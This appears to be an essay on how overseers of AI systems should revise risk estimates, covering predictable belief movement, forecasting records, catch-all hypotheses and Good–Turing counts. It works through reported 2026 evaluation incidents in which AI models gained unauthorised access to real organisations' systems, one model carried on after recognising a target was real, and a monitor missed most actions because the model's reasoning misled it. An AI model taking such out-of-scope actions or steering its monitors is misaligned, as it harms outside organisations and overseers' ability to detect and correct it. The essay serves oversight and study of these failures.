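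Worry can rise predictably even about something that will probably never happen. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. You should be 80 per cent confident that you will see no sign and raise your estimate of that risk to 10 per cent. Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely but probably safe may be in a similar position.

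The size of a predictable rise has a limit, however. Nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their own probability rising x-fold. An overseer at 0.10 should think it at most 20 per cent likely that they will ever reach 0.50, because a higher chance would put their average later estimate above 0.10. Carlsmith had broken a constraint of this kind. Carlsmith's 2021 report put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that the relevant systems would exist by then at 65 per cent. These figures imply a risk of about 8 per cent once the systems exist. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened when facing such systems than an 8 per cent risk would justify, and soon more than doubled the 5 per cent estimate.

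An overseer can run the same check without naming any unknown option. Suppose their estimate is 0.10, and they think there is an even chance that the next round of tests will reveal a way to cheat that nobody has listed. They would raise the estimate to 0.25 if it does and lower it to 0.08 if it doesn't. These average 0.165, not 0.10, so the overseer's judgements are inconsistent, and they should change at least one of them now.

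Carlsmith warns against using the check to defend an old estimate. That estimate may have been wrong, and the person who made it may never have had a view about what they would later believe. If they hold back a justified revision because their earlier self would have found it improbable, they make a second mistake.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the idea into a test that can be applied without knowing what evidence the beliefs are based on. For a yes-or-no question, they measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at one half, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. A Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

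Two tosses of a fair coin show how it works. The probability of two heads starts at 0.25, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the two tosses remove.

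Now suppose three discoveries take an overseer's probability that a system will cheat on an important test from 0.10 to 0.50.

| Probability | Change | Movement | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | | | 0.0900 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.2500 |

The overseer has changed their mind three times, for a total movement of 0.055. Their uncertainty has grown by 0.16, which counts as a reduction of −0.16, so movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 0.215.

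One such path still proves little, because the two quantities need to be equal only on average. A calibrated overseer could follow this path up to one time in five. If the answer became known straight afterwards, the last step to 0 or 1 would add 0.25, bringing total movement to 0.305, more than three times the 0.09 expected at the start. But movement can't be negative, so the total for a Bayesian who starts at 0.10 could exceed 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 at most 5 per cent of the time. By this simple argument, only a total above 1.8 would justify rejecting calibration with 95 per cent confidence. Augenblick and Rabin suggest pooling many paths until the total movement reaches at least 3, which would take about 55 paths like this one.

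Augenblick and Rabin pooled the forecasts of more than three thousand people on nearly three hundred geopolitical events and found 20 per cent more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. The test mainly detects a tendency to drift back towards one half, and it scores any single change from one half as zero. Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one answer. An overseer who worries about always revising upwards could average the signed changes over many questions and check whether the average is close to zero.

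The theorem is harder to apply when awareness grows, because its proof averages over everything the forecaster might learn, using the forecaster's own probabilities. Before the discovery, the overseer had no probability for hearing about outside systems. The question may also have changed. If 0.10 was the probability of cheating by the known shortcut and 0.50 is the probability of cheating in any way, the two numbers answer different questions, so the difference between them isn't movement. Fixing a question whose answer doesn't depend on the list helps, such as whether the system will get any answer in the next hundred runs by means that the test's designers would reject.

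Even then, excess movement over many such questions can't show that an overseer updated badly. They may have responded sensibly to each discovery but left too little room for discoveries in their first estimate. That distinction hardly matters when deciding how far to trust the next estimate.

### The record of AI forecasts

People who forecast AI progress have been surprised several times in a row and have written about how they responded. Much of their work concerns the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

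In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case progress had sped up.

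In February, a new model reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The February measurement was weak evidence, since its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra gave more weight to the model's success, at least some of the time, on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and to reports of AI agents finishing software projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra still put the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year at 10 per cent. Other forecasters had persuaded Cotra that this was a bit high, but after February it seemed about right again.

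In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Cotra had pointed out in January that METR would need new tasks to measure horizons of even 24 hours, and that adding them would somewhat change the mix of tasks. Results on the new tasks therefore can't show directly which of Cotra's two forecasts was closer.

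The movement test can't show whether the revision from 24 hours to 100 was excessive. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of estimates of an open-ended quantity could be highly likely for some Bayesian, because such a quantity has no fixed scale. To test the sequence, one would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was at each step.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes raising an estimate of the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. The estimate rose from about 15 per cent to just under 30 per cent. Two models released in late 2025 had exceeded expectations, but Greenblatt made only a small update in response, since some models are bound to be large jumps. The next model then exceeded expectations as well.

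A second surprise can shift beliefs more than the first. In an invented example, a forecaster gives weight 0.9 to a slow model of progress, under which a jump of this size has probability 0.2, and weight 0.1 to a fast model, under which it has probability 0.7. One jump raises the fast model's weight from 0.10 to 0.28, and a second raises it to about 0.58. The jumps are equally strong evidence, but the second moves the weight further because the fast model is no longer a remote possibility. Under Ortoleva's rule with a threshold of 0.05, the first jump would change nothing, but the forecaster would drop the slow model after considering both jumps together, because their joint probability under it is only 0.04. If the forecaster tested each jump separately, neither would fall below the threshold, so an overseer who applies the rule to one incident at a time could keep excusing incidents indefinitely.

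Greenblatt also had other grounds for the change, including experiments in which AI agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful software work. These showed that Greenblatt had underestimated time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected them to be about 4 times those on METR's tasks, but found a factor of around 20. A calibrated forecaster's estimate of 15 per cent could double up to half the time, so the revision is not a sign of bad updating.

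In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a milder picture for a single year. The table combines results from both.

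| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | 40%, median in Epoch AI's comparison | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60%, median in Epoch AI's comparison | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks), end of 2025 | 62%, median in Epoch AI's comparison | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, Todd | 94% by September |
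| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours, most forecasters | Reached in April |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July |

These misses share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts lay halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, so one mistaken judgement made many forecasts wrong at once. Someone who counted each miss as a separate surprise would overreact.

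In Todd's case, the average matched neither trend, but choosing one model instead would have been risky. The evidence in early 2025 didn't settle which to choose, and a forecaster who chose the slower trend would have done worse than the average. Stating both forecasts with their weights would have avoided the problem. Todd also found a second shared error, treating a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 per cent as much smaller than one from 10 to 20, when both are a doubling. Todd reports better results after correcting both errors at the end of 2025.

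The errors also don't all point the same way. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which was forecast at about $17 billion but reached $30.5 billion.

In November 2026, METR published another finding that many people treated as a surprise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that this led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz thought the speed-up was already obvious, and anyone who agreed had little reason to revise. Outsiders also had trouble judging how far to revise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October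 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, the company under study, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

Replacing a slow model of progress with a fast one would also be too simple. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Greenblatt found that judgement was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. An overseer who has underestimated a system should therefore ask which kind of task they underestimated it on. A system can often check whether it has found a stored answer, so an overseer's old estimates may be most out of date for that kind of task.

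## Re-reading old test records after a discovery

A discovery can change how an overseer should interpret the test records behind earlier estimates. Suppose the overseer's 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04 came from 1,000 earlier runs. In 600 of them the system gave a correct answer and left no trace of the known shortcut, 360 failed, and 40 used the shortcut. Nobody thought to check whether any of the 600 answers came from an outside system. After the discovery, the overseer can treat 600 only as an upper limit on the number of intended solutions.

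### Old evidence and new theories

Philosophers of science know a similar problem from the history of physics. When Einstein published general relativity, astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Physicists regard this as strong support for Einstein, but in 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that the usual Bayesian account can't explain why. On that account, an observation E supports a theory T if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). Once people are certain of E, P(E) = 1, and so:

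P(T | E) = P(T & E) / P(E) = P(T)

Old observations could then never support any theory. In 1992, the philosopher John Earman also discussed the problem of new theories, which is that a theory has no probability for evidence to raise until somebody thinks of it.

The overseer has both problems. Suppose one of the 600 correct answers arrived within seconds, on a task that takes experts hours, and the overseer noticed this at the time but drew no conclusion from it. They can now redo the calculation, starting as if they hadn't yet seen the fast answer. Suppose they would then assign a probability of 0.10 to the system having fetched the answer in that run, and would expect an answer that fast with probability 0.40 if the system fetched it and 0.02 if it didn't. Given the answer's speed, the probability that the system fetched it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.018), or about 0.69.

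Several philosophers defend some version of this procedure. Conditionalising never revives a neglected possibility, so *Open-Minded Orthodox Bayesianism by Epsilon-Conditionalization* (2020) first extends the prior to the new possibility. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, argue that old evidence can support a new theory because the theoretical context has changed. Following Earman, they describe the aim as being open-minded without becoming uncritical.

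Others reply to Glymour that the support comes from discovering that the theory accounts for the old observation. Howson argues that answers of this type can't solve the problem, and that a straightforward classical Bayesian solution exists. An overseer can leave that dispute open, but needs a starting probability that the fast answer has not already influenced.

### The review of 141,006 runs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached another company's systems during a test. This led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to re-read its own records. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a follow-up it published in September.

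| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An incident takes place that nobody notices until August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in the July report takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its disclosure |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account of them |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
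| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the follow-up |

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which, according to Anthropic, Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. In each incident, a model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an organisation that had no part in the test. The model's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but the test environment had a live connection. This happened because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose environment Anthropic was using, had misunderstood each other and left it misconfigured.

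Neither company knew about the connection before the review, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of transcripts. Some of the evidence had therefore been in the files since April, and people found it in a day once they knew what to look for.

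The three incidents involved three models, and each reacted differently to signs that its target was real. The oldest recognised that the system was real and carried on. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and that it would need more tests to be confident.

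A follow-up showed that the warning was justified. Anthropic restarted the newest model from various points in its original run, and it continued the attack on most attempts, so its decision to stop may have been luck. With only one run per model, an overseer can't tell whether a model usually stops or just happened to stop that time.

The follow-up also raised the count to four incidents in seven runs. In July, reviewers had relied on an AI agent's search to collect the relevant transcripts quickly, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million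 transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January.

### Counting only the runs that had the option

A clean record is evidence about an option only if the system could have taken it. Suppose 10,000 runs show no misconduct, the runs are independent, and each has the same chance p of misconduct. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

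(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 runs, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

Suppose the outside route was open in only 100 of those runs. The system couldn't have used it in the other 9,900, so n is 100. The bound on the system's propensity, meaning how likely it is to take the route when it is open, is then about 3 in 100.

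The same point holds for an overseer who compares hypotheses. Suppose the pessimistic hypothesis is that the system uses an open route in one run out of ten, and the optimistic one is that it does so in one out of a thousand. A hundred clean runs with the route open have a probability of about 0.00003 under the pessimistic hypothesis and 0.90 under the optimistic one, so they are almost conclusive evidence for the optimistic one. Runs with the route closed would be clean under either hypothesis, so even 9,900 of them don't directly change the odds. At most they are indirect evidence, since a system that leaves known shortcuts alone may be less inclined to cheat in other ways.

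The system may also need a reason to look for a route. OpenAI reports that before the July incident, there were 198 tasks, out of 898 in the evaluation, that none of its models had answered correctly. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the AI agents discussed with each other during the incident. If an overseer's clean runs all came from tasks the system could solve honestly, the overseer would have learned little about what it does when it can't, even if the route had been open every time.

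The rate in Anthropic's July review was 6 in 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. But Anthropic did not report how many runs had an open connection, and the estimate of propensity depends heavily on that number. Only the top row of the table uses a published figure.

| Runs in which the connection was open | Share of them with an incident |
|---|---|
| 141,006 | 0.004% |
| 6,000 (invented) | 0.1% |
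| 600 (invented) | 1% |
| 60 (invented) | 10% |

The larger September numbers would give a worse estimate. Seven runs out of 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 in 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, even though Anthropic had found another incident since then. The rate fell because the wider scan included training runs, many evaluations unrelated to computer security, and other records. Dividing seven by 141,006 would also be wrong, because the January run was not among the runs reviewed in July.

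METR (2026) announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. How reassuring this is depends on how many of those evaluations gave an agent any way to reach a third party.

An overseer who has no records of runs in which the option was available can create new runs that offer it. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, so the option of going out of scope was available in every run. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic's earlier audits had given no warning of behaviour this severe, and they had never included a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and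 gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

These percentages are probably too high to use as forecasts. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The models also concluded, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

### Sorting the old runs again

The overseer can now define the new category, go back through the 1,000 runs to find those in which it was possible, reclassify them, and estimate how many cases the search missed.

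The definition should cover what the system did and leave out why. A reviewer can check "the answer came from a system outside the test" against logs. The definition's limits need to be clear before anyone starts counting. When Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. Those runs belong in the count if the category is "used an unintended opening", but not if it is "gained unauthorised access to another organisation". The news outlet Axios had a similar problem with wording and corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that the models had not "escaped", since the connection was already open.

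The system's reasons belong in a separate column, because they are harder to establish and may need revising later. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a bad action alone doesn't show misalignment, since the model may have had benign reasons, and that closer investigation has mostly turned up benign explanations. Anthropic's investigation instead led to a less benign explanation. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. By September, after rereading the transcripts and running experiments on them, Anthropic thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. It conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements as evidence of what Claude believed.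 Its description of what the models did had barely changed.

To find the runs where the option was possible, the overseer needs network logs and machine settings. The test plan is not reliable evidence, since the written instructions at Anthropic said there was no connection. Suppose the logs show that the outside route was open in 400 of the 1,000 runs. The overseer had counted 240 of these as solved and 144 as failures, and the other 16 had used the known shortcut.

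The overseer then searches the 240 and finds 120 that fetched their answers. To estimate how many the search missed, they hide 20 artificial cases among the records and repeat the search. If it catches 16, it finds about 80 per cent of such cases, so the true number is probably about 120 / 0.8 = 150, which is the figure the table uses. With only 20 planted cases, this estimate is rough. The search's catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent, which puts the true number between about 127 and 213.

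| | Route open | Route closed | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the test as intended | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| Takes the answer from an outside system | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Fails | 144 | 216 | 360 |
| Cheats by the known shortcut | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The right-hand column gives 0.45 for an intended solution and 0.15 for the outside system, the same figures the overseer got earlier by assuming that one in four apparent successes had fetched the answer. But 0.15 is an average over runs with the route open and runs with it closed, so it is a good forecast only if the next run has the same 40 per cent chance of an open route. If the route is open, the probability of a fetched answer is 150 / 400 = 0.375. If it is closed, the probability is zero, and the old figures of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04 are correct. An overseer who kept using 0.15 without checking the route would be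 wrong in both cases.

Planted cases catch only some of the ways a search can fail. Planting them among the 141,006 runs would not have revealed Anthropic's mistake in July, because the January run was in a set that the search never reached. Planted cases also resemble the cases the overseer already imagines.

The system's own account of what it is doing may also mislead a search. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, an AI that reads transcripts, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. So a second scan that finds the same cases is reassuring only to the extent that it wouldn't miss the same things as the first. The overseer also can't use a search for a known type of incident to find out how many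 types remain unknown.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. This hindsight bias is a particular danger when re-reading records, because the reader already knows the outcome.

At OpenAI, an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access in late May. On 5 July the company opened a security response to a related problem, but the leaders of that response did not realize how significant the team's observations were, and evaluations later resumed. OpenAI now says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

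Whether an observation counts as a warning depends on what the observer thinks it might indicate. Suppose staff logged 200 oddities in May that seemed about equally serious, and one of them was later linked to an incident. A reviewer who starts from the incident sees one ignored warning, but someone reading the log in May would have seen 200 entries, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of mattering. To find out which reading is fairer, a company could give the May log to people who don't know what happened and ask which entries they would have escalated.

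Hindsight bias doesn't excuse everything, though. A reader in May could see that the internet access was disallowed without knowing what would happen in July. That part of the criticism holds up better than the complaint that nobody foresaw where the access would lead. Part of the trouble also seems to have been organisational, since some people at OpenAI knew about the access while others were making the decisions. Asking colleagues might have helped those leaders as much as imagining new possibilities.

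### Counting the same evidence twice

An overseer who re-reads old records can easily count one observation twice, first in setting the starting probability of a new possibility and again in updating it. For example, the probability that the run had fetched its answer from an outside system was 0.10 before the overseer took into account that the answer arrived within seconds, and 0.69 afterwards. If the overseer thinks of outside systems because of that fast answer, settles on 0.69 as a reasonable starting probability, and then updates on the fast answer, the probability rises to 0.98. This is too high, because the 0.69 already included the fast answer.

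One way to avoid this is to divide the records. The overseer can use 500 runs to learn what a fetched answer looks like and how to search for one, then estimate the rate only from the other 500. A stricter safeguard is to let old data count neither for nor against a new hypothesis, by assuming that the hypothesis predicted those data exactly as well as the overseer's old model did. This protects against hypotheses tailored to fit the record, but it would also discard the evidence from the logs that show 120 fetched answers. The stricter safeguard makes more sense when the overseer has only a suggestive pattern.

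Double counting can also make a repaired safeguard look better than it is. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. It also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached the other company's systems. If the incident helped shape that monitoring, the result mostly shows that the company has fixed a known gap. Incidents that weren't used to tune the monitoring would be a better test of how well it will work next time.

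An overseer may also read about the same incident in several reports. Anthropic wrote about its July incidents three times by mid-September, and news outlets covered them again, but there were still only four incidents in seven runs. The four runs against one organisation shouldn't count as four independent cases either, since they shared a test, a model and a misconfiguration. The reports all appeared within weeks of one another in the summer of 2026, partly because that was when people started looking, but the incidents go back to January.

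## Estimating how much is still undiscovered

Once the overseer adds the outside system to the list, the probabilities of the four outcomes again add up to 1, which leaves the overseer as unprepared for the next unlisted option as they were for this one. To leave room for it, they need to add an entry for whatever is still missing and give it a probability. Philosophers have mostly debated whether anyone can justify such a probability, while statisticians have found ways to calculate one from the record of past discoveries.

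### A reserve for "something else"

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the theories they compare, without giving it a numerical probability. Earman later described the catch-all as a well from which each new theory draws its starting probability. Before testing, an overseer could have reserved a probability of 0.02 for the catch-all and scaled the probabilities of the three original outcomes down to 0.588, 0.353 and 0.039.

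The overseer runs into trouble when evidence comes in, because conditionalising on it requires saying how likely it is under every possibility, including "something else". Suppose a run ends in a correct answer within seconds, and the probability of so fast an answer is 0.01 given that one of the three listed outcomes occurs. If "something else" has a prior probability of 0.02, and x is the probability of so fast an answer given "something else", then the new probability of "something else" is 0.02x / (0.02x + 0.98 × 0.01).

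| Probability of so fast an answer, given "something else" | Probability of "something else" afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.67 |

Nobody can say which row is right without knowing what "something else" contains. Romanovskiy quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon on "the utter intractability of the likelihood on the catchall" and argues that this is a worse kind of problem than the ordinary difficulty of working out what a theory predicts. The problem doesn't affect every catch-all. In an example from Sherrilyn Roush, the only alternative to "Mary is pregnant" is "Mary is not pregnant", and the probability of a positive test given that alternative is the test's false positive rate. But if the hypothesis is the standard model of particle physics, the alternative includes theories that nobody has written down. One suggestion is to use the average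 of the listed theories' predictions. Romanovskiy objects that new theories often predict something quite different, as special relativity did when it predicted with certainty that the speed of light is constant.

An overseer's position is somewhere between these cases. If investigators have documented 30 surprises in earlier tests, and 12 of them involved unusually fast answers, x might be about 0.4, which would raise "something else" to 0.45. This estimate of x is probably too high, because people are more likely to notice a surprise when the answer is fast.

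Earman also complained that repeated discoveries use up the reserve. If each discovery takes half of what remains of the 0.02, the sixth starts at about 0.0003, no matter how often discoveries have been happening. And if a new theory draws only on the reserve, the old theories keep their probabilities, but special relativity took credence away from the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham.

Wenmackers and Romeijn respond by keeping the catch-all but leaving its probability and predictions unspecified. In their example, a food inspector expects 1 per cent of dishes to be infected in a careful kitchen and 20 per cent in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all are positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, in a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, in a careless one. If she started with equal probabilities, a careless kitchen is now more than three million times as likely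 as a careful one. But the result was very improbable under both hypotheses, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would always give five positives, so if she gives this hypothesis the same starting probability as the other two, it is now 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen.

She can calculate these ratios without knowing the catch-all's probability, because it cancels out. If that probability has no definite value, it also can't run out, although Wenmackers and Romeijn concede that Earman's worry returns as soon as someone gives it one. More importantly, they concede that the inspector's beliefs become conditional, so she knows what to think only if the truth is on her list. That may be enough for ranking explanations. But an overseer who has to decide whether to run the test again wants to know how likely the next run is to do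 something that isn't on the list, and Wenmackers and Romeijn don't give that probability.

*On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) identifies another drawback. Ordinary Bayesians whose list of hypotheses includes the true one can expect their predictions to approach those of the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee because people could keep adding false hypotheses tailored to past data. The paper restores a form of the guarantee by limiting the credit a new hypothesis gets for old evidence.

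Steele and Stefánsson have a more basic objection. "Everything else" has a definite meaning only relative to a complete set of possibilities, and someone who can't describe that set can't say what remains after removing the items on their list. They admit that vagueness alone isn't an obstacle, since sensible people often reason about things they can describe only loosely. They also consider the reply that the catch-all belongs to a better-informed modeller and that the person being modelled implicitly gives it probability zero, but find this unhelpful because they want to describe how things look to the person. They do accept a "subjective" catch-all, which covers whatever the person suspects they have left out and isn't meant to cover everything.

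The modest version is enough for an overseer, who can make it checkable by predicting that "the reviewers will be unable to file the next run under any of the four outcomes." Nobody needs a complete set of possibilities to understand this prediction, and the reviewers' results will show whether it was right. But it misses surprises that reviewers misfile. The overseer's reviewers would have counted fetched answers as intended solutions, so a reserve defined this way is at best a lower limit on the chance that something new happens.

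The philosopher Michael Strevens points out that people who keep no such reserve, so that the probabilities of their listed hypotheses add up to 1, are committed to betting at terrible odds that nothing new will turn up. Romanovskiy denies that rationality always requires a catch-all, and notes that people often deliberate without any "none of the above" in mind. An overseer has less excuse for leaving it out, because watching for trouble is part of the job and the earlier surprises are on record.

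### A reserve that can grow

A discovery can make people think that less remains undiscovered, but it can also make them think they know less than they had supposed. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, allow for both. They add "none of the above" to the list of known consequences. Each state assigns one consequence to each act, so two acts and two known consequences give 3² = 9 states. Four of these are fully describable, and five include something unknown. Their original theory of reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which those five states have probability zero.

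Karni and Vierø require that people can settle every bet once the facts are known. Nobody can deliver an unknown consequence in a state where none has turned up, so they allow bets to include one only in the other five states. They use a person's preferences among these bets to derive a probability for the unknown and the value the person attaches to it. This value is low if the unknown frightens the person and high if it excites them.

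In one of their examples, a patient chooses between an old medicine with a long record and a new one that did better in trials. The patient may bet that the new medicine is more likely to work and still take the old one, because only the new one might have side effects that nobody has imagined. Someone who believed the list of possible consequences was complete would have no reason to choose this way. Overseers may be showing the same caution when they keep using a well-understood test environment even though a newer one gives valid results more often.

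After a discovery, the probability left for the unknown can fall, rise or stay the same. When explorers found a new region of the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found. When scientists discovered atoms and the structure of DNA, they answered old questions but also learned how much more there was to discover. The table applies this to the overseer's list, starting with 0.02 reserved for the unknown and giving the outside system a probability of 0.05. The probabilities of the old outcomes keep the same ratios to one another.

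| | Before | Reserve halves | Reserve stays the same | Reserve doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the test as intended | 0.588 | 0.564 | 0.558 | 0.546 |
| Fails | 0.353 | 0.338 | 0.335 | 0.328 |
| Cheats by the known shortcut | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Takes the answer from an outside system | no entry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Something else | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

If the reserve stays the same or grows, all of the new outcome's probability has to come from the old outcomes. If the reserve shrinks, the total probability of the old outcomes could rise or fall, depending on how much is assigned to the new one.

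An overseer's bets can again show which column describes them. If the lottery they would accept in exchange for a bet on something unforeseen rises from a 2% to a 4% chance of winning, their sense of ignorance has doubled. But the bets don't show whether that reaction is justified. An overseer who wants a reason to choose one column over another has to look at how often new things have turned up.

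### Counting what has turned up once

The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. Suppose an observer has seen n cases and sorted them into kinds, and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of a new kind is:

f₁ / n

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the n cases at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It is new only if none of the remaining cases is of the same kind, which is true for exactly f₁ of the n cases. The estimate requires no theory of what the unseen kinds are like, so it can be used even when nobody can imagine them.

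Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, one involving four runs and the other two involving one run each. If each incident counts as its own kind, and all the runs without an incident count as one more kind, two kinds appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run brings a new kind of incident is therefore 2 / 141,006, or about 1.4 in 100,000. Six runs involved incidents, so if the next run does too, the estimated chance that the incident is a new kind is 2 / 6, or one in three.

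Even the arithmetic behind these numbers is fragile. With only two kinds seen once, a rough 95 per cent interval for the first estimate runs from about 0.2 to 5 in 100,000. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. The three incidents differed in model and organisation, but all involved unauthorised access. Someone who sorted by type of misconduct would have six cases of a single kind, no kind seen once and an estimate of zero. The overseer's 1,000 re-sorted runs also give an estimate of zero, because the four outcomes are so broad that each appears many times. That result shows only that the categories are too coarse to reveal anything rare.

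Anthropic's reviewers were also looking for only one class of event, so a run with any other kind of surprise would be among the 141,000 counted as ordinary. At best, 1.4 in 100,000 estimates the rate of further incidents of that class.

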